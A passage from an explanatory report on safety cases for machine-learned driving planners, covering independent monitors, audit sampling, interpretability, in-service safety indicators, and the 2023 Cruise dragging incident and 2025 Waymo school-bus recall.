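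4. The simulator is credible. The evidence is paired runs on a track and about 3,000 recorded near misses, all of which the simulator can reproduce.
5. The fallback works. The evidence is tests in which engineers disable a camera, cut a data link or stage a collision, and check where and how the car stops. A planner that confidently misjudges a gap never triggers the fallback.
6. Changes are controlled. The evidence is a frozen network, a record of every version and a set of tests for each release. Retraining can alter any decision the planner makes.

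The fourth claim is the weakest part of the safety case, because nearly all the evidence for the third comes from the simulator. One omission can also defeat several claims at once. If the hazard analysis overlooks low sun, the engineers will probably leave it out of the simulator and the tests too, and the results will look excellent despite the omission.

Even without such overlaps, small doubts add up. An assessor who is 95 percent confident in each of six unrelated claims should be only 74 percent confident that all six are true. To be 95 percent confident in the whole case, the assessor must be about 99 percent confident in each claim.

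### The same case with a monitor

With an independent monitor, the top claim stays the same, but the claims beneath it change.

| Claim | Without a monitor | With an independent monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement complete | Rules must cover every fatal hazard | The monitor also covers unlisted hazards that it can measure, such as a solid object ahead |
| Training adequate | A main support for the top claim | Background evidence |
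| Failure rate low | One fatal error in 10 million hours | One potentially fatal error in 10,000 hours |
| Simulator credible | Must include almost every cause of fatal error | Must produce realistic errors for testing the monitor |
| Fallback works | Must handle faults and departures from the ODD | Must also handle a veto halfway through a turn |
| Changes controlled | Most failure-rate evidence starts again | A 30,000-hour test and a check for new kinds of error |
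| Monitor effective | Not needed | Misses at most 1 error in 1,000 |
| Monitor independent | Not needed | Shares almost no causes of failure with the planner |

The failure-rate claim becomes much easier to support, because a test fleet with safety drivers can gather 30,000 hours on real roads instead of relying on the simulator. The fallback claim becomes harder to support, because the car must now stop safely in more places and false alarms will trigger some of those stops. The independence claim is now the weakest, because of common causes of failure.

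### How an assessor can test the case

Under the new UN rules, the authority reviews the safety case (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). According to Sidley, the draft rules let authorities demand demonstrations, audits or further testing. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the accompanying draft guidance covers the structure of a safety case and the authority's confirmatory tests but adds no obligations. GlobalAutoRegs also lists experts' criteria for auditing a manufacturer's safety management system among the inputs to the guidance.

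How to test whether a safety case is suitable remains unsettled. In a paper of 2 October 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the European Commission put this among the matters that need further work. Until the guidance goes further, an assessor could combine the UN rules with the AMLAS documents, starting with the weakest claim and asking the developer:

- If the planner misjudges an oncoming car's speed, what else in the vehicle could detect the error before the collision?
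- Which hazards did the team discover only after writing the requirement, and how?
- How many networks did the team train and test before choosing this one?
- Which conditions inside the ODD have no matching real-world runs?
- What test result would have stopped the release?

The assessor should then demand the records that support the answers, including the reward function and every change to it, the results of rejected networks, the log of who had access to the verification scenarios, all safety-driver takeovers, and the raw recordings of serious incidents. The network version in the car must exactly match the one in the test records.

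An assessor who can't repeat all 30 million hours of simulation can audit a sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs from the developer's log give the same results when repeated, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 logged results are wrong. This audit checks only the developer's records, so the assessor also needs new scenarios to test the planner. The International Transport Forum recommends randomising and updating these scenarios so that manufacturers can't design for a fixed set. Some should start close to danger, as the verifiers' trials did for the wheeled robot. For the unprotected turn, these should include gaps just below 7 seconds, degraded camera images and oncoming drivers who speed up. A smaller set of turns on a track, with a dummy vehicle, can then show whether the real margins match the simulated ones.

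Some findings should stop an approval until the developer has dealt with them:

- The planner makes a potentially fatal error in a fresh test, and the developer cannot say how often similar errors will occur.
- The developers trained on the verification scenarios or tuned the planner to them.
- The ODD includes a condition for which there is neither a validated simulation nor enough road driving.
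- The claimed failure rate comes from cars with a safety driver or a monitor that the production car lacks.
- The company has withheld or misdescribed a serious incident.

The remedy may be a narrower approval. If the evidence is lacking only for low sun, the authority can exclude unprotected turns into low sun, provided that the car can reliably recognise low sun and take another route. Recognising low sun then becomes a safety function with its own failure rate.

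### Explaining an error in learned weights

Engineers can often trace a failure in ordinary software to a line of code, but an error in a trained planner may involve millions of weights, none of which is wrong by itself. If a planner fails in a scene with glare, for example, engineers can replay the scene without it to test whether glare triggered the error, but this does not explain why the network learned to respond badly to glare.

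Engineers can investigate that by searching the training record for low-sun turns and then running an experiment. Suppose they retrain ten copies of the planner with extra low-sun scenes and ten with the same number of extra scenes of other kinds. If nine of the first group now wait at the junction and only two of the second do, a shortage of low-sun scenes was probably the cause. They need several copies because training involves chance, so two networks trained on identical scenes can behave differently.

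Engineers can also look inside the network for signals that rise and fall with the oncoming car's speed, alter them and see whether the decision changes. This may locate part of the mechanism, although the network could use other signals in other scenes. A written explanation that the network produces alongside its path is weaker evidence, because it is another learned output and may have little to do with how the network chose the path.

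A planner's error may also begin well before the harm it causes, so Imrie and colleagues want the log of erroneous behaviour to record sequences of states and actions, rather than just the single outputs that a log for an image classifier might record.

The International Transport Forum recommends designing AI systems so that people can explain how particular inputs led to particular decisions, in order to keep identified risks from resurfacing. AMLAS treats interpretability as a safety requirement only where it affects safety. Both aims suggest testing an explanation by its predictions. If engineers attribute a crash at a junction to glare making the planner underestimate a car's speed, the planner should also misjudge cars in glare at other junctions, and perhaps when changing lane. Engineers can check this in scenes they haven't already used. An explanation that fits only the original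 crash gives an authority little reason to believe that retraining has removed the cause.

A monitor helps to prevent crashes and to investigate them. Its log would contain a second measurement of the oncoming car's speed, which investigators could compare with the planner's behaviour.

### In-service reporting and safety indicators

Evidence gathering continues after approval. Under the UN rules for in-service monitoring, manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving. The draft guidance contains reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. A proposed addition listed by GlobalAutoRegs would call for systematic safety analyses after deployment. The International Transport Forum also wants reports to include the distance driven and the environment, because an authority can learn little from ten near misses in low sun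 unless it knows how many turns the fleet made in those conditions.

The inputs to the UN guidance mention safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Suppose the case claims that at most 1 turn in 1,000 leaves a margin of less than 1.5 seconds. A fleet of 1,000 cars making ten turns a day each should then average no more than 10 such turns a day. With an average of 10, chance would produce more than 20 in a day only about once in 600 days, so a count of 21 would justify an investigation long before a fatal collision.

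This indicator fails if it uses the planner's own measurements. In the low-sun turn, the car would log a gap of 6.3 seconds when the real gap was about 5. The developer has to either recalculate gaps from later images, in which the other car is closer and easier to locate, or collect evidence from outside the vehicle.

### Staged release and retraining

A developer can limit the harm from a mistaken safety case by releasing the planner in stages. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, drives 30,000 hours in a month. If the planner's rate of fatal collisions is 100 times the limit, the developer can expect 0.3 fatal collisions in that month, compared with 3 for a fleet of 1,000. But a month without a fatal collision in the smaller fleet supports only a claim of at most one per 10,000 hours, so the decision to expand has to depend mostly on near misses and other indicators.

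Retraining makes evidence harder to accumulate. AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every update. The hazard analysis and the paired runs that tested the vehicle's motion will usually remain valid after a new release, as will tests of simulated camera images if the cameras stay the same. Results that depend on the planner's decisions need fresh tests or a strong argument that the decisions have not become worse. If a company retrains every month, its count of driving hours restarts with each version. A fleet of 1,000 cars would accumulate about 300,000 hours per version, enough to support a claim of one fatal collision in 100,000 hours, which is 100 times the limit.

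Change control therefore has to cover more than the network's weights. Changing the camera, map, reward function, operating city or fallback can also invalidate evidence. The developer should list in advance which changes require which tests, and keep the old version ready in case the new one performs worse.

### Cruise, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a car driven by a human hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped, then pulled forward and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

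Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked the woman and the other vehicle before the impact. The car then classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to three errors, about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car was. The analysis concluded that a human driver would have done better.

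The dragging became a regulatory matter partly because of what Cruise disclosed. Cruise acknowledged in a statement that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, stating in part that the company had failed to mention the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed Cruise's dealings with regulators. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and that, according to the review, Cruise's written report to NHTSA mentioned the dragging. The public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes, so outsiders can't check all of it. An assessor needs the recording itself and should not depend on the company's account of it.

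Cruise recalled its cars in November 2023 and changed the software so that they would stay where they were after a similar collision.

A monitor would probably not have prevented the first impact. Fox Business reports that the car could not have predicted the other driver's collision with the woman, and it slowed only slightly before hitting her. An ordinary path monitor might also have approved the pull-over, because the road ahead could be clear while a person lay under the car. But a simple rule could plausibly have prevented the dragging. The car had tracked a pedestrian until impact, so a separate component could have blocked all movement until a person confirmed where she was. This failure belongs under the fifth claim in the example safety case, because the manoeuvre meant to make the car safe caused further injury. A test of fallback stops would have missed it if the test never included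 a person under the car.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. According to Waymo's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus would set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The report also mentions features that keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. This suggests that a rule to keep out of a bus's way may have overridden the rule to wait.

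The federal inquiry began with a media report of one incident, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* adds that Atlanta's schools reported six cases and mentions video from the buses. Texas officials reported another 19. The buses' cameras provided evidence independent of how Waymo's cars had interpreted the scene.

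*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covered software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release. Those dates suggest that an update introduced the defect or made it worse, a kind of regression that change control should catch. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November, before it announced the recall in December, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*.

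The update may not have been enough. Austin's school district recorded five more violations in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. The last came two weeks after Waymo finished updating the fleet. Waymo nevertheless believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, later began investigating an Austin incident of 12 January 2026 and similar ones. The investigation was still open in September 2026.

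A monitor that checked only for free space would not have helped, because the road beside a stopped bus may be clear until a child runs out. A monitor with the school-bus rule and its own way of recognising the lights and stop arm plausibly would have helped. Waymo says its cars already have a separate layer that checks paths against traffic law. If that layer was active in these cars, it lacked the right rule, misread the bus or made the same mistake as the planner. A developer who wants credit for a monitor has to show that it covers the particular hazard.

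### What fleet crash records can show

Waymo's crash record still compares well with that of human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* quoted company figures of 80 percent fewer injury crashes, 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. The pedestrian figure matches the "twelve times fewer" in Waymo's recall announcement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025).

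Such percentages depend on which human crash rate the company compares against. City streets have different crash rates from motorways, and human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported that a robotaxi company would have to report. Small crash counts also make the percentages uncertain. Suppose human drivers would have had 40 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 4. The best estimate is a 90 percent reduction, but even allowing only for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 97 percent.

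Deaths are rarer still. At the 2025 national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human traffic would average about 2.2 deaths over 200 million miles, the driverless distance Waymo has reported. A fleet with the same death rate would have about an 11 percent chance of no deaths over that distance. Injury crashes allow an earlier and more precise comparison, but it would not include the school-bus violations unless a car hit someone. The International Transport Forum recommends supplementing simple comparisons with like-for-like ones.

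As with supervised fleets, even a perfect comparison would measure the planner and its safeguards together. If Waymo's separate layer had stopped 1,000 potentially fatal errors in those 200 million miles (about 10 million hours of city driving), the planner alone would be making one every 10,000 hours. The crash record would look the same if the planner were far better and the layer had stopped none. To credit the record to training, Waymo would have to publish how often each safeguard intervened and replay those moments without it.

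A comparable record for a planner without a monitor would need driverless miles with no employee in the car or close behind it, crash counts that use the same definitions, and a list of every onboard component that can override the planner. Waymo's fleet has the separate layer, and people supervised Wayve's London rides when they began. Tesla is a closer candidate because it uses an end-to-end system and has moved some employees out of its Austin robotaxis, but The Drive reported that those employees were following in chase cars. A fleet of 1,000 unmonitored cars, each driving ten hours a day at 20 miles per hour, would take about 1,000 days to match Waymo's 200 million miles.
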